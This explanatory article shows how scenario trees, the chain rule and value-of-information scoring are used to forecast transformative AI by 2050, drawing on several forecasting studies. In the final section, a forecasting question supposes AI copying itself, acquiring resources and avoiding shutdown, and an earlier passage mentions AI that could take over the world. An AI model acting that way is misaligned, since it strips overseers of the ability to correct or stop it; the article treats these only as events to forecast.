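# Forecasting transformative AI by 2050 with scenario trees: why the branches multiply and how forecasters trim them

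## Scenario trees and the question of transformative AI by 2050

A scenario tree is a diagram that breaks a forecast into smaller questions. It starts from the present and splits at each question into branches for the possible answers, each with a probability. AI forecasters use such trees, or reasoning of the same form, to estimate when transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive.

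The probability of transformative AI by the end of 2050 is hard to estimate directly, because human history contains perhaps two changes of that size, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, which is too few to give a frequency. Forecasters have to build the estimate from nearer and more ordinary developments, such as how long a task AI systems can finish alone in 2030 or whether governments restrict the training of larger models.

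### From branches to a forecast

A node is a point in the tree where a question is answered. Each possible answer is a branch, and the branches that leave a node must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 1. A path is one full sequence of answers from today to the deadline. The number on a branch is the conditional probability of that answer given the earlier answers on the same path.

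The chain rule of probability turns these numbers into a forecast. For a path with answers A₁, A₂, … Aₙ,

P(path) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of the outcome is the sum of P(path) over all the paths that contain it.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster builds a tree from two questions. The first is whether an AI system will outperform human researchers on projects that take a month by the end of 2030, which the forecaster gives a probability of 0.6. The second is whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2050, which the forecaster gives 0.8 if the first answer is yes and 0.4 if it is no.

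| AI beats researchers by 2030? | Transformative AI by 2050? | Calculation | Probability of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |

Two of the four paths contain the outcome, so the forecast is 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64. The second factor in each product has to be a conditional probability, because early success at research makes the later outcome more likely. Multiplying 0.6 by the overall 0.64 would treat the two events as unrelated and give 0.38 for the first path instead of 0.48. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths, so large trees need trimming.

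Forecasters have answered conditional questions very like the one in this example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI progress in the next few years would squeeze six years of advances (2018 to 2024) into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If the 8% and the 18% come from the same people, the chain rule caps how likely they can have thought those scenarios: that probability times 0.18 cannot exceed 0.08, so it was at most about 44%. (The cap is strict for one person's answers and only approximate for a group's medians.)

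A scenario tree has only chance nodes, where the outcome is outside the user's control, and it yields a probability. Many forecasters call it a decision tree, but a decision tree also has choice nodes, where the user picks a branch. Analysts solve a decision tree backwards from its tips, averaging over the branches at chance nodes and taking the best branch at choice nodes, to find a recommended action. In a scenario tree, other people's decisions count as chance events, so an outside forecaster would assign a probability to "Congress caps the size of training runs by 2032", even though it is a choice for Congress.

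In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because they can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how likely the event is under each of two policies. In a scenario tree, the forecaster can do this by putting the policy choice at the first node and reading the branches for each policy separately.

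### A date and a test

Every path through a scenario tree has to end in a yes or a no, so it needs a deadline and a test that somebody else could apply. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will know how to grade the prediction a year from now. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and of the ten from the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

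Vague terms can still be useful when an event is far off. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see where it is and plan for it, but as they climb, they cannot say which step took them into it. A vague term may be enough for planning, but a scenario tree needs a clearer one, because forecasters cannot add up the probabilities of the paths that lead to transformative AI without knowing which paths count.

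The choice of test can move the answer by decades. AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers at leading AI venues since 2016, asks about both "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. A forecaster relying on these medians would give the first milestone a slightly better than even chance of arriving before 2050 and consider the second unlikely by then.

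Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not support this explanation, because machines that "could be built" need not be in use. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so people who expect machines to beat workers at every task by 2047 have little reason to expect automating every occupation to take another 69 years. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two questions are framed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both and recommends quoting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Researchers' expectations have since moved earlier, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

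But deployment matters when the outcome being forecast is a changed society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products include it; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. If AI followed the same timetable from a breakthrough in 2028, the gains would come between 2048 and 2068, which could be before or after the 2050 deadline. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the electrical timetable looks more like a slow case than a central one.

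Transformative AI comes at the far end of that sequence. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this testable, forecasters often substitute a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. AI could easily meet those two tests many years apart.

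Someone also has to apply the test. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and settles some long-range questions by having the panel vote on them later. The probability that the panel will agree on something differs from the probability that it is true. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had reported a probability of agreement as if it were a probability of truth, and the institute changed the wording.

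### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's current figures, from a survey in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

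The years are conditional, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, rather than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is midway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so around 2057. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.

The same panel also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Since agriculture is one of Karnofsky's two yardsticks, the combined 35% is a fair proxy for the probability of transformative AI by 2040. The panel's AGI answers imply only about 20% (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians. Both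 answers could also be right, because AI could transform the economy while still performing worse than the best professionals in a few occupations.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts with a simulation model, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human ones without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Neither milestone would require society to have been transformed, and the forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

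That assumption means the forecasts cover only one branch of the tree. The group had been unclear on this until August, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To get an overall probability, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If they put that chance at 30% and think a slowdown would rule out the milestone before 2028, a 50% forecast for that date becomes 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

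Ord's forecast falls between the panel's and the AI Futures Project's. The Forethought essay gives a median of 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, with superforecasters and the general public furthest behind. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to reach a time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, meaning that it could complete software tasks that take skilled humans that long with an 80% success rate. AI reached that horizon in April. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving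 an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

This is a reason to adjust the panel's 40% upwards, though it is hard to say how far. The large forecasting errors were about what AI can do. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and a test for transformation would measure something closer to those effects.

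Earlier forecasts for AGI change which branches of a scenario tree need detail. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that sets a fairly low bar for AGI, was about 2070. A forecaster could then have worked out the few paths that led to transformative AI by 2050 and left everything else as a plain "no". By early 2026 the site's median was about 2033. Because 2050 is now close to some median forecasts and well past others, forecasters need to detail both sides of the tree, including believable accounts of a 2050 in which AI stalled, spread slowly or was effectively restricted.

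### More than one number

A scenario tree is useful because it shows how forecasters can reach the same probability for different reasons. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.9 to AI beating human researchers by 2030, then 0.7 to transformative AI if it does and 0.1 if it does not. The total is 0.63 + 0.01 = 0.64, the same as in the first tree, but the two forecasters disagree about the branches. The first thinks there are other routes to transformative AI, while the second thinks there are hardly any. If 2030 passes without the milestone, the first forecast drops to 40% and the second to 10%.

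A forecast date often hides the reasons people disagree about AI. Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreements to whether current methods will scale all the way to AGI, how quickly society will adopt the results, and how fast capability will grow once AI does AI research. They describe "economic skeptics" who may accept early dates for the technology but expect the economy to change in the 2040s or later. If forecasters give only a date for transformation, these skeptics look the same as people who doubt the technology. A tree with separate nodes for capability and adoption puts the two groups on different branches and shows the specific point on which they disagree.

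People can also use the nodes to decide what to watch for. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which events would make them revisit their plans, and suggest AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November in response to a sign of this kind. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They kept the simulated futures that matched the new figure, set aside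 the rest, and moved their dates earlier. The reliability of the new dates depends on METR's one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

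## Why the number of paths grows so fast

The two-question tree for transformative AI had four paths and needed three probabilities (0.6, 0.8 and 0.4). Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths, so n questions give 2ⁿ paths.

To count the probabilities, count the nodes. The first question has one node. The second has two, because the forecaster asks it once after a yes and once after a no, and the nth has 2ⁿ⁻¹. Each node needs one number, since the other branch gets whatever remains. The total is

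1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1.

Suppose a forecaster asks one yes-or-no question for every two years from 2027 to 2050. That makes only twelve questions, but the full tree has 4,096 paths and needs 4,095 probabilities. At a minute each, estimating them would take about 68 hours. Half of that time would go on the last question, which has 2,048 nodes, one for each possible history of eleven earlier answers, and only one of those histories will happen.

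Even with a computer, a tree soon becomes unmanageable as variables are added. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) gives a problem with 50 two-valued variables as an example of one too large to draw as a tree. The tree would have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ paths, and a person supplying one probability a minute would need about two billion years.

Decision analysts faced the rapid growth of paths long before AI forecasters did. Howard Raiffa, who made decision trees standard at Harvard Business School, adapted them from game trees. He told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that his less mathematical audiences could not follow an analysis without one. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, describes a standard tree with only four moves: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an action, learn the truth. Two branches at each move produce 16 paths, few enough to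 draw on a blackboard.

Larger trees soon stop fitting on a page. Practitioners call an overcomplicated tree "a bushy mess", according to *Decision analysis in projects*, an article from the Project Management Institute. In *Decision Analysis Basics*, Richard de Neufville of MIT draws a tree with two choices and two chance outcomes at each of two stages, which gives 16 outcomes. He asks his students when it becomes a "messy bush", then considers three choices and three chance outcomes at each of three stages, which gives 3⁶ = 729 outcomes.

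Decision trees have a further problem that scenario trees avoid, because analysts have to compare policies, which are complete plans that fix a choice at every choice node. Analytica's software manual *Encoding Decision Trees* gives an example in which adding one stage raises the number of possible policies from 8,192 to 536,870,912.

### Asking the same questions again

Each question appears only once in the twelve-question tree, but many factors that matter for transformative AI can change several times before 2050. For example, governments could restrict AI in 2031 and relax the rules in 2037. A tree that tracks such changes must repeat the same questions in every period.

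Take five variables with three possible states each:

| Variable | What it tracks | States |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | How fast the computing power available for AI increases | Slow, on trend, fast |
| Algorithmic progress | How fast better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result | Slow, on trend, fast |
| Automation of AI research | How much of the research AI does itself | Little, about half, nearly all |
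| Regulation | How tightly governments limit the training and use of AI | Loose, moderate, strict |
| Supply shocks | Disruption to the supply of chips, electricity or finance | None, mild, severe |

A single period has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. The years from 2027 to 2050 make eight three-year periods, and any combination can follow any other, so the number of paths is 243⁸, or 3⁴⁰, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that evaluated a billion paths a second would need about 385 years, even with the probabilities already supplied.

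That is a small model for this subject. It has no variable for public opinion, war or how quickly businesses adopt AI, and each step covers three years. A sixth variable with three states would multiply the number of paths by 3⁸, or 6,561.

The deadline matters as much as the number of variables, because each extra period multiplies the paths by another 243:

| Deadline (end of year) | Periods | Paths |
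|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | 243 |
| 2032 | 2 | 59,049 |
| 2038 | 4 | about 3.5 billion |
| 2050 | 8 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Forecasters who expect an early date therefore have fewer paths to examine. Someone who expects the question to be settled by the end of 2029 could look at all 243 combinations in an afternoon. The median expert on the LEAP panel, who expects AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, has to cover all eight periods.

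A path can stop once transformative AI arrives, because nothing later affects the forecast. But even if half of the surviving branches ended this way in every period, about 10¹⁷ paths would remain.

A distant deadline also makes it harder to know which variables to include. A forecaster who drew a tree in 2002 for the year 2026 would have had little reason to add a node for the supply of graphics chips, which were then used mostly for video games.

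### The order of events

Sometimes a forecaster cares more about the order of events than about the state of the world in each period. A cap on the size of training runs might delay transformative AI by years if it came before AI could do most AI research, but have little effect if it came afterwards.

Ten events that will all happen can occur in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders, because any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on. If any of the events might never happen, the number of possible sequences rises to 9,864,101. A tree that asks only whether each event happens by 2050 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, but it puts the early cap and the late cap on the same branch.

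The order of events is different from the order in which a forecaster writes down the questions. If the probabilities are consistent, the chain rule gives the same total whichever question comes first, but the order of the questions can change the amount of work. Shenoy considers it a weakness of trees that they require a complete order even when the problem supplies only part of one.

Putting events in the order they are discovered can also make the probabilities harder to estimate. In Shenoy's medical example, a doctor sees a symptom before learning about the disease, so the tree requires the probability of the disease given the symptom. Doctors usually know how often the disease produces the symptom, and have to calculate the other probability from that. An AI forecaster has the same trouble when a consequence becomes visible before its cause. For example, it is fairly natural to estimate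 how likely a government is to restrict chip exports if a secret project has made a breakthrough, but a tree in order of discovery requires the probability of the breakthrough given the restrictions.

### Paths are cheap, probabilities are not

A tree can have many paths and still require few judgements. If the twelve questions were independent, the forecaster would need only twelve probabilities, and a computer could quickly multiply them along all 4,096 paths. The forecaster needs all 4,095 probabilities only if every answer depends on the whole history before it.

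| What each answer depends on | Paths | Probabilities needed | Time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 4,096 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| The previous answer | 4,096 | 23 | 23 minutes |
| The previous two answers | 4,096 | 43 | 43 minutes |
| All earlier answers | 4,096 | 4,095 | 68 hours |

In the second row, the first question needs one probability and the other eleven need two each. In the third row, the first question needs one, the second needs two and the remaining ten need four each.

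Shenoy's medical example can be simplified in a similar way. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom. A full tree of these three yes-or-no variables needs seven probabilities. But once the doctor knows whether the patient has the pathological state, also knowing whether they have the disease doesn't help predict the symptom. Five probabilities are then enough: one for the disease, two for the state and two for the symptom.

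The gap is much wider in the five-variable example. A node with three branches needs two numbers, so if every variable in every period were independent of everything else, the forecaster would need 5 × 8 × 2 = 80. With full dependence, the forecaster needs one fewer than the number of paths, which is still about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. (Every node with b branches adds b − 1 paths to the tree and needs b − 1 numbers, and the tree starts with one path.)

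But the five variables affect one another. AI that does nearly all AI research should speed up algorithmic progress. A severe supply shock would slow compute growth and might lead governments to change their rules. A forecaster who used the 80 independent numbers would give far too little probability to futures in which several things go fast together or go wrong together. Those futures probably determine whether transformative AI arrives by 2050.

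It is too pessimistic, though, to assume that every probability depends on everything that happened earlier. Regulation in 2050 may depend a good deal on regulation in 2047 and hardly at all on whether there was a mild chip shortage in 2028. Most of the probabilities in the full tree would be nearly the same as others in it, which is why merging paths that lead to the same situation can shrink the five-variable example so much.

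### More detail without more accuracy

It is tempting to think that a tree with more questions must give a better forecast. Arithmetic gives no such guarantee. In the first example, the forecaster gave transformative AI a probability of 0.8 if AI outperforms human researchers by 2030. Suppose they now split that branch by asking whether the United States will cap training runs by 2035, and give the cap a 30% chance. They put transformative AI at 0.59 with the cap and 0.89 without it. The new total for the branch is

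0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.89 = 0.80.

The forecaster now has three numbers instead of one, but they still average to 0.8. The split can be useful to anyone who wants to know what a cap would do. It improves the forecast only if working through the two cases reveals something the forecaster had missed and so changes the average.

Splitting can reduce some errors. If the forecaster's guesses for the two cases are each typically wrong by ten percentage points, for unrelated reasons, the combined figure will typically be wrong by about eight. But if both guesses are ten points too low because the forecaster underestimates AI progress in general, the combined figure is also ten points too low. Adding branches does not correct errors of this kind, and Todd's review of recent AI forecasts found that nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

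Shorter time steps have the same weakness. Replacing the eight three-year periods with 24 single years takes the five-variable tree from 3⁴⁰ paths to 3¹²⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷. Nobody knows enough to say how regulation in 2041 will differ from regulation in 2040, so the forecaster would mostly be making up the extra probabilities.

The US Navy's research office funded an early attempt to control this growth, a computer system to help task force commanders build decision trees under pressure. *Decision Structuring Aid* (Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues, 1977) describes model building as the most time-consuming and difficult part of decision analysis. The system started with a small tree, looked for the places where more detail was most likely to clarify the decision, and asked the commander about those. For example, it asked whether any event could cause the loss of more aircraft in an air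 strike. It then tested each suggested event on the existing tree and added it only if it might change the decision. For a scenario tree, the equivalent test is whether adding an event could noticeably change the final probability.

### Early maps of the routes to human-level AI

AI researchers tried to map the way to human-level AI well before forecasters began to assign it probabilities. In October 2009, 13 specialists met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap. The organisers wanted milestones along an agreed path so that the field could measure its progress.

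Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) report in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that the participants at first had neither a clear starting point nor an agreed destination. They chose human child development as a guide and arranged seven milestones on a grid, with axes taken from two theories of how children's minds develop. The milestones ran from learning to play video games in general, through preschool learning, reading comprehension and school learning, to a test of whether AI could do the jobs people are paid to do. The group placed the milestones "without any specific routes between them".

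Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), attribute the failure to a lack of consensus, as researchers tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own work. The organisers eventually compared human-level AI to a mountain with many routes to the top, where it is hard to tell which is the easiest. Even seven milestones can occur in 5,040 different orders, which helps explain their difficulty.

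Child development would have been a poor guide for choosing among those orders. Gruetzemacher and Paradice note that by 2019 language models could already do elementary reading comprehension, which sits fairly high on the grid. The models had learned this by training on text, without going through anything like a preschool stage. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought progress in games and language had arguably covered more than half of the grid, but they warned against treating this as a realistic measure of how close human-level AI was.

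They proposed replacing the roadmap with a directed graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Paths that split in a graph can meet again, which they never do in a tree, so the mapmaker does not have to draw the same future twice. For example, if there are ten stages with two possible situations at each, and every situation can lead to either situation at the next stage, there are 1,024 routes. A graph can show them all with 20 points, where a tree would need 2,046. The saving holds only if what happens next depends on the current situation and not on how the world got there.

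One technique they favoured, scenario network mapping, brings about 20 people together for several days and typically produces 30 to 50 linked scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional scenario planning. Another, the fuzzy cognitive map, weights each arrow by the strength of the influence it represents, which makes it possible to compute a forecast. They also suggested collecting opinions online from hundreds of experts.

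Gruetzemacher and Paradice offered the failure of the 2009 workshop as the best evidence for these techniques. This is weak support, because the failure of one method does not show that another will work. A graph can include every researcher's favourite route, so it could have recorded the disagreement in Knoxville rather than failing because of it. But the arrows in most such graphs represent causes, so a forecaster would still have to decide how probable each route was.

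## Choosing which questions belong in the tree

The first way to keep a scenario tree small is to include only questions whose answers would change the final forecast. Suppose a forecaster would give transformative AI by 2050 the same probability whether or not the European Union amends its AI law in 2029. Adding that question would double the number of paths in the tree without changing the forecast. Most questions would change the forecast at least a little, so forecasters need a way to rank them.

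### Value of information

A question's value of information is how much a forecaster expects its answer to improve a later forecast. Forecasters measure the improvement with a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecaster who gave 0.8 to an event that occurs scores better than one who gave it 0.64.

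Let U be the final outcome, C a yes to the intermediate question, and p the current forecast, P(U). If an answer moves the forecast from p to q, the forecaster now expects the new number to outscore the old one by

G(q) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The value of information (VOI) is the average of this gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × G(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × G(P(U | not C)).

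Take the forecaster who gave AI a 0.6 chance of outperforming human researchers by 2030, and gave transformative AI 0.8 if it does and 0.4 if it does not, for a total of 0.64. A yes would move the forecast from 0.64 to 0.8, for a gain of

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.64) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.36) = 0.088.

An answer of no would move the probability to 0.4, for a gain of 0.171. The value of information is 0.6 × 0.088 + 0.4 × 0.171 = 0.121, measured in bits because the logarithms are base 2. Learning for certain whether transformative AI will arrive by 2050 would be worth 0.943 bits to this forecaster, so the question about researchers is worth 13% of the maximum.

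The same forecaster might rate two other questions as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI outperform human researchers by 2030? | 60% | 80% | 40% | 13% |
| Is spending on AI data centres higher in 2030 than in 2028? | 50% | 74% | 54% | 3.4% |
| Does AI double a country's GDP in one year by 2030? | 0.5% | 99% | 63.8% | 0.3% |

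A doubling of GDP would nearly settle the forecast, but the forecaster thinks it very unlikely and would learn almost nothing if it didn't happen. The more mundane question about spending is therefore worth eleven times as much.

Dropping a low-value question leaves today's forecast as it is. The cost comes later, when the forecaster has one sign fewer to learn from.

Besides scoring high, a useful intermediate question has to resolve well before the deadline and have its own test. "Will transformative AI arrive by the end of 2049?" would score close to the maximum, but it would be no easier to answer than the original question.

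### The conditional-trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find high-value questions. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Its final question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so the study tests the method but gives no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

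The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that would raise this probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030. They chose the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They repeated this for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070, which produced a single path of worsening signs. Most people understood the format within ten minutes. The researchers offered a $1,000 prize to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and later wished they had, because calculating the value of information requires that number.

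Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with dates and tests. One expert, for example, worried that small groups would become able to make a virus that could end humanity. The finished question resolves as yes only if 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists agree by 2030 that such a pathogen is possible or probably will be within 70 years. At least 30% must also agree that someone could probably make it for under $5 million.

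Eight superforecasters, whose average forecast of extinction was 0.25%, spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these quick ratings, and others from colleagues standing in for the experts, to draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, 13 from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six rating each one.

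| Question | Superforecasters' chance of yes | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly (by 2050) | 6% | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics (by 2030) | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 33% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
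| No capable AI system shows good signs of being aligned (by 2070) | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches graduate students in an exam (before 2040; from Metaculus) | 53% | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The values are average shares of the maximum. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). If the two sets were equally informative, a gap that large would appear about once in 40 tries. Among later questions, the interview questions were on average 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

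The ninefold figure probably overstates what the interviews achieved. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and the people who wrote those questions were mostly not trying to inform forecasts about extinction. Most of the interview questions, however, had already been screened for value, partly using ratings from the same eight people.

The ninefold advantage also depends partly on one superforecaster's answer, and would fall to roughly sixfold without it. This person gave the lockout question a 0.5% chance of a yes, but said a yes would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question was therefore worth 25% of the maximum to them, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

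The answer is consistent, even though it gives a high value to a dramatic and very unlikely event. Half of this person's total risk came from scenarios with the lockout (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, out of 0.001). A rare event can account for that large a share only when the final outcome is also rare. If the forecast is 64%, an event with a 0.5% chance can account for at most half a percentage point of it.

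The ratings weren't stable, either. Two months earlier, in the quick round, the same person had valued the lockout question at 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick and slow ratings was 0.03. Every superforecaster who rated the revenue question in the quick round gave it no value, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the slow round. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, though one person's strong view of the million-deaths question probably explains much of that. Quick ratings by the experts' stand-ins did no better for 2030, since a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the list came second with the actual experts. A minute's thought about each question is therefore unlikely to identify the best ones for a tree.

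To build a tree, the researchers needed to know how combinations of answers affected the risk of extinction. They asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no for four of the top questions, and seven replied. Each person had to give a probability for every combination and a forecast of extinction under it, which comes to 31 numbers for a tree with only four intermediate questions. On average, their forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Their average forecast of extinction in this survey was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% earlier, partly because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs. Recent news may have changed their minds, or thinking through 16 futures may have. If thinking through the futures did, the tree improved the forecast in a way that value of information doesn't measure.

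These rankings would not apply to a tree for transformative AI by 2050. The exam question was of almost no use to the superforecasters because AI at that level would barely change their forecast of extinction, but it would probably be one of the best questions for forecasting transformative AI.

The method is also slow. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. Part of this is now feasible. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) present a system that automatically writes and later resolves large numbers of forecasting questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They built it to test AI forecasters, which requires varied and difficult questions, so someone trimming a tree would still have to work out which questions were informative. Nobody appears to have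 repeated the conditional-trees study with a larger panel. When its first questions resolve in 2030, the researchers could check whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

### Looking for questions that would settle a dispute

A question can be valuable to one forecaster and worthless to another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity for four months, but neither side changed the other's views much. In April and May 2023, the institute followed it with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the result.

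The 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100. The initial median was 0.1% among the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 25% among the 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The medians ended at 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments.

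Participants also looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers should bring the two sides closer. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The researchers calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

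One question can settle a large disagreement if the two sides disagree only about its answer. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it did not. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. This contradicts the Forecasting Research Institute's suggestion that no single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement. The Institute reasons that if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. The sceptics and the concerned experts had no question like Alice and Bob's because they disagreed about what would follow from the same events. Both groups, for example, gave AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant fields about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100.

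That is also why some obvious questions did badly. The question of whether American economic growth would average over 4% from 2023 to 2030 had no value to the median person in either group. Disagreements about transformative AI by 2050 are often about the pace of progress and adoption, so near-term questions should do more to narrow them, though the collaboration did not test this.

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it respected would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about leading alignment researchers. These questions understandably scored well, since such people would presumably have good reasons for changing their minds. But the questions would make poor nodes in a tree, because the forecaster would still have to work out what those reasons might be.

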